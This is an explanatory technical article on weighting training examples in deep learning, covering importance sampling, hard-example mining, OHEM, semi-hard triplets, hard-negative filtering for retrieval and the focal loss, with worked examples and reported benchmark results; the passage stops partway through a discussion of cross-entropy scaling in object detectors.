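# Weighting training examples in deep learning: hard-example mining, focal loss, importance sampling and weights learned from validation data

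## What a weight on a training example can change

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a recorded label, such as the name of the animal in it. The model is a function that turns inputs into predictions using adjustable numbers called parameters. In deep learning the model is a neural network, which may have billions of parameters. A loss function scores each prediction, and the loss is higher when the model gives the recorded label a lower probability. Ordinary training counts every example equally and adjusts the parameters to minimize the mean loss.

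Many training methods give up this equality and attach a weight to each example, a number that multiplies the example's loss or gradient during training. The methods differ in how they set the weight. Some raise it for hard examples, those on which the current model has a high loss. Others lower it for high-loss examples because their labels may be wrong. Some base it on the rarity of the example's class or the size of its gradient, and others choose the weights so that the trained model does better on data held back from training.

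It helps to sort these methods by whether they minimise an explicit function of the parameters and, if they do, whether that function measures performance on data outside the training set. A method can do the first without the second, so even a clear objective may be one that nobody wants for its own sake.

### The average training loss and the weighted loss

Write θ for the parameters and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example i out of n. The average training loss is

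L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ).

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, call this quantity the empirical risk and distinguish it from the expected risk, the mean loss over the whole distribution from which the examples come. The goal is to make the expected risk small, but computing it requires knowing that distribution, so training minimises the average over the sample instead. For a model fixed in advance, the average over independent draws is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk. For the trained model, the average is usually too low, because training adjusts the parameters to make these particular losses small.

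A full gradient of L needs a pass over all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic algorithm of deep learning, avoids that cost. It draws one example at random, or in practice a small batch, and moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of its loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ_i(θ),

where η is the step size. If every example has the same chance of selection, the expected gradient equals the gradient of L, and the single steps scatter around it.

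The weighted loss replaces the equal shares by numbers w_i:

L_w(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ).

Setting every w_i to 1/n gives the average training loss, but what counts as one example is still a choice. A language model has a loss on every token (a word or piece of a word), so averaging over tokens weights each document in proportion to its length. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, describes a compromise in which each token in a sample of n_i tokens gets weight 1/√n_i. A sample 16 times as long as another then counts 4 times as much instead of 16. In a comparison over 100 billion training tokens, the average score on vision-language tests rose from 61.81 to 62.54. The gain is small, and the comparison does not isolate which sample lengths produced it.

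### Drawing an example twice as often

Instead of multiplying an example's gradient by a weight, a method can draw the example more often. If training draws example i with probability q_i and leaves its gradient alone, the expected gradient is Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i. With uniform draws and weights w_i, it is (1/n) Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i. The two are equal when w_i = n q_i, so every sampling rule is equivalent, on average, to a weighting rule. For example, if training draws the third of four examples twice as often as each of the others, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Uniform draws with weights 1, 1, 2 and 1 give 5/4 times the same expected gradient, and a step size 4/5 as large makes up the difference.

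Weights can also change how much the gradient varies around its average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, considered a population of two groups with shares 0.4 and 0.6 and a data set that contains them in shares 0.9 and 0.1. Resampling corrects the mismatch by drawing the two groups with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Reweighting keeps the biased draws and multiplies each group's gradients by its share of the population divided by its share of the data, which is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for the first group and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for the second. Both methods give the right expected gradient, but in the mean squared gradient the second group's term carries a factor of 0.6 under resampling and 3.6 under reweighting.

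The choice between resampling and reweighting can decide where training ends up. In a one-parameter example from An and colleagues, the loss has its lowest point at θ = 1, where the second group's loss has its minimum, and a shallower minimum at θ = −1. At a step size of 0.5, SGD with resampling stayed near 1, while SGD with reweighting went from 1.1 to −1 in a few steps. Near θ = 1, each step multiplies the expected squared distance from the minimum by a constant, which must be at most 1 to meet their stability condition. For these group shares, the constant is 0.55 with resampling and 1.30 with reweighting.

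Recent work on language models also treats sampling share and loss weight as separate controls. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on seven parts general-knowledge text to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, with the text unchanged, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 31.40 to 32.27. Doubling the weight also raised both scores when the mixture was 3:1. Most of these results come from single runs, so the gain of under a point on MMLU is weak evidence of improvement. Doubling the weight also changes both the objective and the noise in training, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

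### Noise, objective and path

Unequal treatment can have three different effects on training, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A weight can reduce gradient noise without changing the objective, which is the purpose of importance sampling. This method draws examples with unequal probabilities q_i and divides each gradient by n q_i. The expected gradient is then Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i / (n q_i), which equals the gradient of L. *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm* (Needell, Srebro and Ward, 2013) gives an extreme case with N + 1 loss functions of two parameters, in which only one function depends on the first parameter. Uniform sampling takes N + 1 steps on average to draw that function once. Its curvature is N times that of each of the others, so sampling in proportion to curvature draws it half the time.

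Sampling examples unequally generally changes the objective unless each example's update is divided by its sampling probability. Needell and colleagues show this with the Kaczmarz method, an algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. It picks one equation at a time and moves the current solution to the nearest point that satisfies it, which involves dividing by the squared length of the equation's row of coefficients. If the algorithm picks rows in proportion to their squared length, this division cancels and the iterates approach the ordinary least-squares solution. If it picks all rows equally often, the division remains and acts as a weight, so the iterates approach the solution of a weighted least-squares problem, which is generally different. In both cases, noise keeps the iterates some distance from the solution unless the steps are small.

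With fixed weights, the new objective is L_w. When the weights depend on the current model, the step Σ w_i(θ) ∇ℓ_i(θ) is not the gradient of Σ w_i(θ) ℓ_i(θ), because the product rule adds a term for the change in the weights. If the weight depends on the loss alone, w_i = φ(ℓ_i), the step still follows the gradient of an objective, Σ Φ(ℓ_i), where Φ is a function whose derivative is φ. For instance, weighting every example by its own loss minimises half the sum of the squared losses. The focal loss, which was developed for object detection and gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, is also an explicit function of the parameters. If a weight depends on the size of the gradient or on the other examples in the batch, such an objective may not exist.

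Finally, weights sometimes change only the path of training. If one setting of the parameters minimises every example's loss at once, it also minimises L_w for any positive weights, so the weights affect only how training reaches a minimum. Large neural networks often come close to this situation. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights altered such networks early in training and that the effect then faded. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later supplied a theory for this pattern. The path can still matter in practice, because training may stop early and, where there are several minima, the path determines which one training reaches.

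### Weights that follow from a target

Choosing weights requires a generalisation target, which is a stated measure of performance on data outside the training set. The target might be the error rate on new draws from the same source, the mean loss in some other population, or the balanced error, which averages the error rate over classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The usual stand-in for the target is the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out examples not used to fit the parameters. In the standard procedure that Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal describe, one fits several candidate models on the training set, keeps the one that does best on the validation set, and then estimates its expected risk on a separate test set. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, also choose the example weights to lower the validation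 loss. In either use, the validation loss estimates the target only if the held-out examples come from the target distribution.

There is one classical case in which the weights follow from the target by plain algebra. Suppose the training inputs have density p_tr(x) and the inputs of interest have density p_te(x), while the probability of a label given an input, p(y|x), is the same in both. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The target is the mean loss under p_te. Multiplying and dividing by p_tr(x) gives

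∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p_te(x) p(y|x) dx dy = ∫∫ [p_te(x)/p_tr(x)] ℓ(x, y) p_tr(x) p(y|x) dx dy.

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution of the loss weighted by the importance ratio p_te(x)/p_tr(x). The derivation requires p_tr(x) to be positive wherever p_te(x) is, because no weight can make up for inputs that never occur in training.

Suppose 80% of the training photographs show daylight and 20% show night, but the model will be used on both equally often. Weighting each photograph by the ratio of its group's share in use to its share in training gives daylight photographs a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night photographs a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the model's mean loss is 0.1 by day and 0.6 by night, its average training loss is 0.20. Its weighted loss is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, which equals its mean loss over an even mixture. The method has an explicit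 objective, the weighted loss, and that objective estimates the target, the mean loss in use.

Whether the ratio is the best weight depends on the model and the amount of data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data the ratio is optimal when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels. Byrd and Lipton give the intuition that a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. Shimodaira also found that uniform weights are asymptotically optimal if the model is correctly specified, a position reflected in the title of *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023). For moderate samples, the best choice lies between uniform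 weights and the full ratio.

Weighting by the plain ratio is unstable in small samples because a few examples with large weights can dominate the sum. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe a common remedy, also due to Shimodaira, which raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/2, the weights of the day and night photographs become 0.79 and 1.58. The weighted loss is then a biased estimate of the target, but it varies less from sample to sample.

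Weights in the training loss can also differ from those in the target when some sources have noisier labels than others. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression on data from several sources that share the same true parameters but have different amounts of label noise. In this setting, the best weight for a source is inversely proportional to its noise variance, so a source with four times the variance of another gets a quarter of the weight, however much it matters in the target. These weights help to estimate the parameters without changing the target.

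### Four examples to compare the methods

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how the methods differ. Each input has two features, each recorded label y is +1 or −1, and the true label is always the sign of the second feature. A logistic model with parameters θ computes the probability of the label +1 by applying σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to a weighted sum of the features. If z is y times the feature vector, the probability of the recorded label is p_t = σ(θ·z), the loss is −ln p_t, and its gradient is −(1 − p_t) z. The current parameters are θ = (1, 0), so the model uses only the first feature and ignores the second, which determines the true label.

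| Example | Label × features | p_t | Loss | Gradient norm | Negative gradient | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.94, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 | (0.15, 0.05) | correct |
| B | (0.41, 1) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 | (0.16, 0.40) | correct |
| C | (−1.39, 2) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.95 | (−1.11, 1.60) | correct |
| D | (−1.39, −2) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.95 | (−1.11, −1.60) | wrong |

Examples C and D have the same loss, confidence and gradient norm. The model misclassifies C, but it classifies D correctly, and D's loss is high only because the recorded label is wrong. A good classifier for this problem needs a positive second parameter, which a step on C raises and a step on D lowers by the same amount.

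Any rule that computes weights from these three quantities alone must give C and D the same weight, and at equal weight their effects on the second parameter cancel. Raising their shared weight only makes the first parameter decrease faster. C and D tie exactly at the parameters (1, 0), but not where the second parameter is nonzero. A and B increase that parameter slightly, after which C has a lower loss than D.

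Ren and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. Methods for noisy labels emphasize examples with a low loss, while hard-example mining emphasizes those with a high loss. Without a definition of an unbiased test set, they argue, correcting a biased training set is an ill-defined problem. A single correctly labelled held-out example with a first feature of zero would be enough to choose between C and D, because a small step on C lowers the loss on that example and a small step on D raises it.

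## Hard-example mining, from face detection to embedding models

An object detector has to find every object of certain kinds in a picture and mark where each one is. A common approach is to classify a great many regions of the picture, each as either a class of object or "background". Almost all regions are background. Shrivastava and colleagues (2016) note in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that a detector that slides a window over every position and scale may have to classify 100,000 background regions for each object. If an earlier step proposes likely regions, the ratio may still be 70 to 1. Many of these background regions show only sky or grass, and a half-trained model already classifies them correctly.

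Hard-example mining searches a large pool of examples for those on which the current model does badly, and trains only on them. The chosen examples get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

### Bootstrapping a face detector

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, built a system that classified windows of 19 × 19 pixels as face or non-face. Collecting faces was simple, but every window without a face is a valid negative example, so even a few pictures supply an unmanageable number of them. Their "boot-strap" strategy kept the number down:

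1. Start with a small set of non-face examples.
2. Train the classifier on the current examples.
3. Run the detector on random images, and add every window that it mistakes for a face to the training set as a new negative.
4. Return to step 2.

The final training set held 4,150 face patterns and 43,166 non-face patterns. On 301 good-quality portraits, the system found 96.3% of the faces with 3 false detections. On 23 more varied pictures, it found 79.9% of 149 faces with 5 false detections. The experiments varied the classifier, the distance measure and the face model, but not how negatives were chosen, so we cannot tell from them how much bootstrapping contributed. Sung and Poggio justified the loop by arguing that such new examples steer the classifier away from its current mistakes, which is a reasonable heuristic but does not identify a function that the loop minimises.

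### Why mining is exact for support vector machines

For one type of model there is such a function. A support vector machine (SVM) gives an input x a score f(x) = β·x, where β is its parameter vector, and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. Training minimises

½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)),

where C is a constant and each term of the sum is a hinge loss. The hinge loss is exactly zero when y_i f(x_i) is at least 1, which means that the model classifies the example correctly and with some margin to spare.

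Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, analysed a mining algorithm that keeps a small cache of examples. It trains the SVM to its optimum on the cache, then searches the full dataset for hard examples, defined as those with y f(x) below 1. If the cache contains all of them, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it optionally drops cached examples with y f(x) above 1, adds at least one missing hard example and trains again. This definition of a hard example is wider than Sung and Poggio's because it includes examples that the model classifies correctly but with too small a margin.

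The algorithm finds the solution for the full dataset. When it stops, every example outside the cache has zero loss, so the cache objective and the full objective are equal at the current β. At any other β the full objective is at least as large as the cache objective, because losses cannot be negative. The β that minimises the cache objective therefore minimises the full objective too. The algorithm must stop eventually, since each round strictly raises the minimum of the cache objective and there are only finitely many possible caches. In practice Felzenszwalb and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds under a memory limit, so their detectors only approximated this solution.

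Mining of this kind minimises the ordinary SVM loss with less computation. The objective is unchanged, so every example still counts equally.

The argument holds only if easy examples have zero loss and the objective has a single minimum. A neural network trained with the loss −ln p_t meets neither condition. A region with p_t = 0.999 has a loss of only 0.001, but 100,000 such regions add up to 100, so leaving them out changes the function being minimised. For models other than SVMs, such as shallow neural networks and boosted decision trees, Shrivastava and colleagues describe the usual procedure as training to convergence on the objects and some random negatives, collecting false positives from a larger set and training again, usually just once. They note that it has no convergence proof.

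### Online hard example mining

Deep detectors need hundreds of thousands of SGD steps, and stopping to search for hard examples between rounds would slow them badly. The method of Shrivastava and colleagues, online hard example mining (OHEM), freezes the model for only one batch at a time. They built it into Fast R-CNN, a detector that processes each image once with a large convolutional network and then classifies the proposed regions with a smaller one. A training step runs as follows:

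1. Draw two images and compute the features of each with the convolutional network.
2. Pass all proposed regions, thousands per image, through the smaller network and compute the loss of each.
3. Sort the regions by loss. Take the worst one, delete any region with a lower loss that overlaps it heavily, and repeat with the next worst. Overlapping regions share most of their features, so without this step the same mistake would count several times.
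4. Keep the worst remaining regions, 128 in all, and compute gradients for these alone.

Standard Fast R-CNN instead draws its 128 regions at random, with a fixed ratio of objects to background. As a crude form of mining, it also takes only background regions that overlap an object a little. OHEM needs neither rule. If the model gets worse at detecting a class, the losses on that class rise until its regions enter the batch.

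Shrivastava and colleagues compared the methods on VOC07, a benchmark with 20 object classes. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which counts all classes equally and is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms.

| Regions used in each step | mAP, smaller network (VGGM) | mAP, larger network (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 at random, with the overlap rule | 59.6 | 67.2 |
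| 128 at random, without the overlap rule | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| All regions (batch size 2,048) | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| The hardest 128 (OHEM) | 62.0 | 69.9 |

With VGG16, OHEM gained 2.7 points over the standard method. Training on all regions alone gained 1.5 points, so selection itself accounts for about 1.2. Results varied by class, with average precision rising from 37.8 to 46.5 for bottles but falling from 74.6 to 71.2 for aeroplanes. On COCO, a larger and harder benchmark with a stricter measure, OHEM raised average precision from 19.7 to 22.6.

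The extra forward passes lengthened a VGG16 training step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds, which increased the total for the 80,000 steps of the VOC07 runs from about 13 hours to 22. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, so the results do not show which is better for a given amount of computing time.

Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well each method fitted the training data. They saved the VGG16 models every 20,000 steps and computed each model's average training loss over all regions. OHEM reached the lowest loss, lower even than the run that trained on all regions.

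This is surprising, because training on all regions follows the gradient of that average and OHEM does not. If the all-regions run had reached the minimum of the average loss, OHEM could at best have matched it. The all-regions run must have ended above the minimum, and OHEM reduced the same loss further in the same number of steps. So at least part of OHEM's benefit seems to come from reducing the average training loss faster, and its better test scores are weak evidence that hard regions should get more weight in the objective. Step size may explain some of the difference. A mean gradient over 128 hard regions is usually larger than one over 2,048 mostly easy regions, although Shrivastava and colleagues did tune the learning rate of the all-regions run and settled on three times the usual value for VGG16.

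OHEM almost has an explicit objective. If it didn't delete overlapping regions, it would minimise a top-k loss, which is the total loss on each image's k highest-loss regions, averaged over images. Because it does delete them, a tiny change in the parameters can change which of two overlapping regions is kept, and therefore which of their neighbours are kept, so the total loss on the selected regions can jump. With or without deletion, the function depends only on training images. The focal loss keeps every region, so it needs no selection step.

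### Triplets and the semi-hard rule

A face-recognition system must compare people who never appeared in its training data, so it cannot rely on a fixed list of classes. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph x into an embedding f(x), a vector of length 1, so that photographs of the same person lie close together. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph a, a positive p of the same person and a negative n of someone else. The triplet loss is

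max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α),

with a margin α of 0.2. Like the hinge loss, it is exactly zero for easy examples, here those in which the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin. Most possible triplets soon become easy, and random selection then wastes most of the computation.

Searching the whole training set for the hardest negatives takes too much computation, and Schroff and colleagues warn that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the result. Example D in the earlier table was mislabelled in this way. They instead searched within batches of about 1,800 photographs, but picking the hardest negatives early in training could still make the network collapse, mapping every photograph to the same point. They therefore chose "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. If the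 squared distance from the anchor to the positive is 0.5, the squared distance to a semi-hard negative is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The formula for the loss suggests why this helps. In a collapsed network all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of α, or 0.2. When the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, the loss is above 0.2, and a network that trains only on such triplets can lower its loss by collapsing. Semi-hard triplets have losses between 0 and 0.2, so collapsing would raise their loss.

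If training used every semi-hard triplet, the rule would give weight 1 to triplets whose loss ℓ is below α and weight 0 to those whose loss is above it. Since this weight depends only on the loss, training would follow the gradient of an explicit objective, the sum of min(ℓ, α) over triplets. A collapsed network has the highest possible value of this capped loss. However, the triplets that the network gets most wrong contribute no gradient. FaceNet uses only some of the semi-hard triplets in each random batch, so the capped loss describes its training only roughly.

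In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) traced the failure to two problems with the gradients. First, a gradient step pushes the negative's vector in the direction opposite to the anchor's. If the two vectors are almost parallel, the push mostly shortens the negative's vector, and rescaling it to length 1 undoes the shortening. At an angle of 10 degrees, only about 17% of the push turns the vector. Second, all embeddings depend on the same parameters, so a step that moves the anchor towards its positive tends to move a nearby negative with it.

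Xuan and colleagues changed the loss so that, whenever the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, training ignores the positive and only pushes the anchor and negative apart. This let them train on the hardest negatives and improve on the best earlier retrieval results for image datasets with large variation within each class. Hard negatives therefore need not cause collapse, at least when the labels are right. However, *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) cites a proof by Levi and colleagues that, under an assumption of randomised labels, the best solution to the triplet loss is a collapsed one.

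Semi-hard negatives also worked in a large commercial system. The search system described in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) relied on them alone. Because it did not need the very hardest negatives, it could find semi-hard ones by searching one random part of the index.

### Hard negatives for text retrieval

Text retrieval is now one of the main uses of hard negatives. A retrieval model turns queries and passages into embeddings and returns the passages most similar to a query, often so that a language model can read them before it answers. The usual training loss for a query q is

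−ln [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ_j exp(s(q, d_j)/τ)) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, d⁺ is a passage labelled as relevant, the d_j are negatives and τ is a constant called the temperature.

Ideally the sum would run over every negative passage in the collection, as Qu and colleagues (2020) point out in *RocketQA*. This is not feasible for MS MARCO, a benchmark built from Bing search questions, because it has 8.8 million passages. The substitute that takes the least compute is in-batch negatives, which are the relevant passages of the other queries in the batch. These are close to random and soon become easy. The most similar passages contribute far more to the full sum. At a temperature of 0.05, one passage with similarity 0.7 adds about as much as 22,000 passages with similarity 0.2. Mining hard negatives can thus approximate the loss over the whole collection.

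*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports how much harder negatives improved retrieval on MS MARCO. The measure, MRR@10, is the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage, counted as zero if none is in the top ten and scaled here from 0 to 100. Random in-batch negatives gave 26.1, and negatives from the keyword-search method BM25 gave 29.9. ANCE, which periodically searches the collection for negatives using the model being trained, reached 33.0. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since Qu and colleagues reached 32.39 with in-batch negatives alone, using large batches and a different pretrained network.

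A negative that was hard at the start of training may be easy later. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) replaces a negative once its similarity to the query shows that it is no longer hard. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026), a model for text and other media, searches for text negatives again about ten times in each pass through the data. These updates keep the negatives hard but change the terms in the loss during training. Many developers mine negatives only once, before training, because repeatedly searching a large collection is complex and takes a lot of computation.

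### Relevant passages mistaken for negatives

A search for passages that resemble a good answer also finds good answers that nobody has labelled. Qu and colleagues examined the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. For the question of how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked "negative" explained how to convert between the two units.

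Their experiment shows how much harm such false negatives can do. Without mined negatives, their model had an MRR@10 of 33.32. Adding unfiltered top-ranked passages as negatives lowered it to 26.03. They then used a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the query and passage together, and kept only passages it scored below 0.1 for relevance. With these negatives, MRR@10 was 36.38. The harm was smaller on Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions, where the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages was 68.9% without mined negatives, 68.0% with unfiltered ones and 73.2% with filtered ones.

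Running a cross-encoder on every candidate takes a lot of compute. In *NV-Retriever*, Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024) studied filters that take less because they need only the similarity scores from mining. One existing filter skips the first few ranks, and another drops every passage above a fixed score. Neither uses the labelled passage's score. Moreira and colleagues therefore set the limit relative to that score, either at a fixed margin below it or at a percentage of it. A limit of 95% worked best. With that limit, if the labelled passage scores 0.80, a negative must score below 0.76.

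The training loss cannot be used to choose this percentage, because a stricter filter makes the task easier and so tends to lower the loss whether or not the model improves. Moreira and colleagues judged the filters by retrieval accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. The choice of filter therefore depends on how well the model generalises, although the training loss is still computed only on the training pairs.

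They also found that the model used for mining matters. With the 95% limit in place, negatives from BM25 led to worse retrieval than random negatives, so passages that are hard for a keyword search may be of little use for training an embedding model. The best negatives came from two embedding models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The 95% rule has since become common. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a software library for embedding models, recommends it with ten or fewer negatives per query, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) applies it to images of document pages. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), a retrieval model for Turkish, uses different rules. Its training procedure takes the 100 most similar passages for each query, skips the first 10, removes those that come from the query's source document or have a cosine similarity above 0.95, and keeps seven of the rest. The similarity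 limit is meant for queries with more than ten relevant passages, where skipping ten does not remove them all. This limit is much looser than the 95% rule, since a false negative with a similarity of 0.90 would pass it even if the labelled passage scored only 0.80.

In-batch negatives can be false too. *RzenEmbed* (2025) leaves a negative out of the loss for a query if it is too similar to that query's relevant passage.

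Other developers use language models to judge candidate negatives. *ARHN* (2026) relabels hard negatives with open-source language models, on the grounds that false negatives produce conflicting gradients and push queries away from relevant text. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) uses GPT-4o to compare 40 candidates per query with the labelled passage for completeness and accuracy. If fewer than 30 true negatives remain, a language model writes enough new ones to reach 30.

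## The focal loss in object detection

The detectors that Shrivastava and colleagues trained with OHEM classify a few thousand proposed regions per image. A one-stage detector skips the proposal step and classifies about 100,000 boxes, known as anchors, which cover the image in a fixed grid at several sizes and shapes. Only a few anchors contain an object, so the small losses on the background can add up to far more than the losses on the objects. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the anchors and reduced the loss on the easy ones.

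### The formula

The loss −ln p_t is known as cross-entropy. The focal loss multiplies it by two weights:

FL = −α_t (1 − p_t)^γ ln p_t.

The first weight, α_t, equals α for an anchor on an object and 1 − α for an anchor on background, however hard the anchor is to classify. The second weight, (1 − p_t)^γ, falls towards zero as p_t, the model's predicted probability for the recorded label, approaches 1. The focusing parameter γ sets how fast the weight falls. When γ = 0, the loss is cross-entropy with class weights.

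With γ = 2 and without α_t, the focal loss is 100 times lower than cross-entropy at p_t = 0.9 and about 1,000 times lower at p_t = 0.968, but at most 4 times lower when p_t is 0.5 or less. Suppose an image has 100,000 background anchors at p_t = 0.99 and 10 object anchors at p_t = 0.1. The total cross-entropy is about 1,005 for the background and 23 for the objects, so the background contributes 98% of it. The total focal loss is 0.1 for the background and 18.7 for the objects, so the background contributes about 0.5%.

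### What it does to the gradient

The weight (1 − p_t)^γ varies with the model's parameters, which adds a term to the gradient. Writing p for p_t and leaving out α_t, the product rule gives

d/dp [−(1 − p)^γ ln p] = −(1 − p)^γ / p + γ (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient:

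g = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

The same factor applies to every parameter, because the parameters affect both losses only through p. The second term is positive, since ln p is negative. It arises because a rise in p lowers the weight as well as the cross-entropy, so the focal loss falls faster than it would if the weight were fixed.

For the four examples introduced earlier, with γ = 2, the factors are as follows.

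| Example | p_t | Weight (1 − p_t)² | Gradient factor g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| D (wrong label) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.16 |

The factor exceeds 1 for hard examples. At γ = 2, it does so when p_t is below about 0.3 and peaks at 1.22 near p_t = 0.1. The focal loss is therefore steeper than cross-entropy where the model is badly wrong, even though its value is lower everywhere. C's gradient is a little over 12 times as large as A's under cross-entropy and about 2,000 times as large under the focal loss.

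D, whose label is wrong, gains as much as C. Lin and colleagues point out that the focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. The focal loss suits problems with many easy examples and few wrong labels.

### The RetinaNet experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the loss in RetinaNet, a one-stage detector in which one small subnetwork classifies the anchors and another adjusts their boxes. Each anchor gets a separate yes-or-no prediction for every object class. The classification loss is the sum of the focal losses over all anchors, divided by the number of anchors assigned to objects. Adding the loss on the box positions gives an explicit objective on the training images.

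The results are in average precision (AP) on COCO. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the object's box enough. COCO measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The first attempt used plain cross-entropy, and training diverged. A new network normally gives every prediction a probability of about 0.5, so each background prediction starts with a loss of 0.69. Lin and colleagues changed the starting bias of the last classification layer to −ln((1 − π)/π) with π = 0.01, which is about −4.6. Every prediction then starts at a probability of 0.01, which lowers the starting loss on each background prediction to 0.01. With this one change, cross-entropy reached 30.2 AP.

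Class weights added a little. Cross-entropy scored 10.8 with α = 0.25, 31.1 with α = 0.75 and 28.7 with α = 0.99. The focal loss added more, with the best α for each γ:

| γ | Best α | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 31.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

At γ = 2, the best α gives background anchors three times the weight of object anchors, even though the focal loss is meant to keep background from dominating training. The focusing factor already removes most of the background loss, so the objects no longer need extra weight. Lin and colleagues chose γ and α with a small search for the best AP on 5,000 validation images.

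They also measured how a trained model's loss was distributed across about 10 million background windows and 100,000 object windows. Changing γ made little difference among the object windows, where the hardest fifth accounted for roughly half of the loss. It mainly affected the background windows, where raising γ to 2 concentrated the vast majority of the loss in a small fraction of hard cases.

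The exact formula of the focal loss matters little. A different curve, −ln σ(γx + β)/γ, where x is the log-odds of p_t and β shifts the curve, reached 33.8 and 33.9 AP with two settings of γ and β. Like the focal loss, it is much flatter than cross-entropy for examples the model already classifies correctly.

With a larger network, the focal loss reached 36.0 AP, while the best of nine OHEM settings, which trained on 128 anchors at a time, reached 32.8. With 512 anchors and the same rule for removing overlaps, OHEM fell to 27.6. Keeping all anchors at reduced weight therefore worked better here than discarding most of them, but this comparison can't show whether the anchors need different weights at all.

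Lin and colleagues overstate their case when they credit RetinaNet's accuracy to the loss and not to the design of the network. In their own experiments, going from cross-entropy with the best α to the focal loss gained 2.9 points, while going from one anchor shape per position to nine gained 3.7.

### Cross-entropy at a suitable scale

In *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) later trained RetinaNet with plain cross-entropy and got slightly better results than with the focal loss. They argue that imbalance harms training by making the classification gradient the wrong size, and that reweighting examples is only one way to correct this.

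The argument starts from an untrained network that gives every prediction the same probability p. Let N_f be the number of predictions that should be "yes" and N_b the number that should be "no". If all predictions respond alike to a change in the parameters, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to

N_b p − N_f (1 − p).

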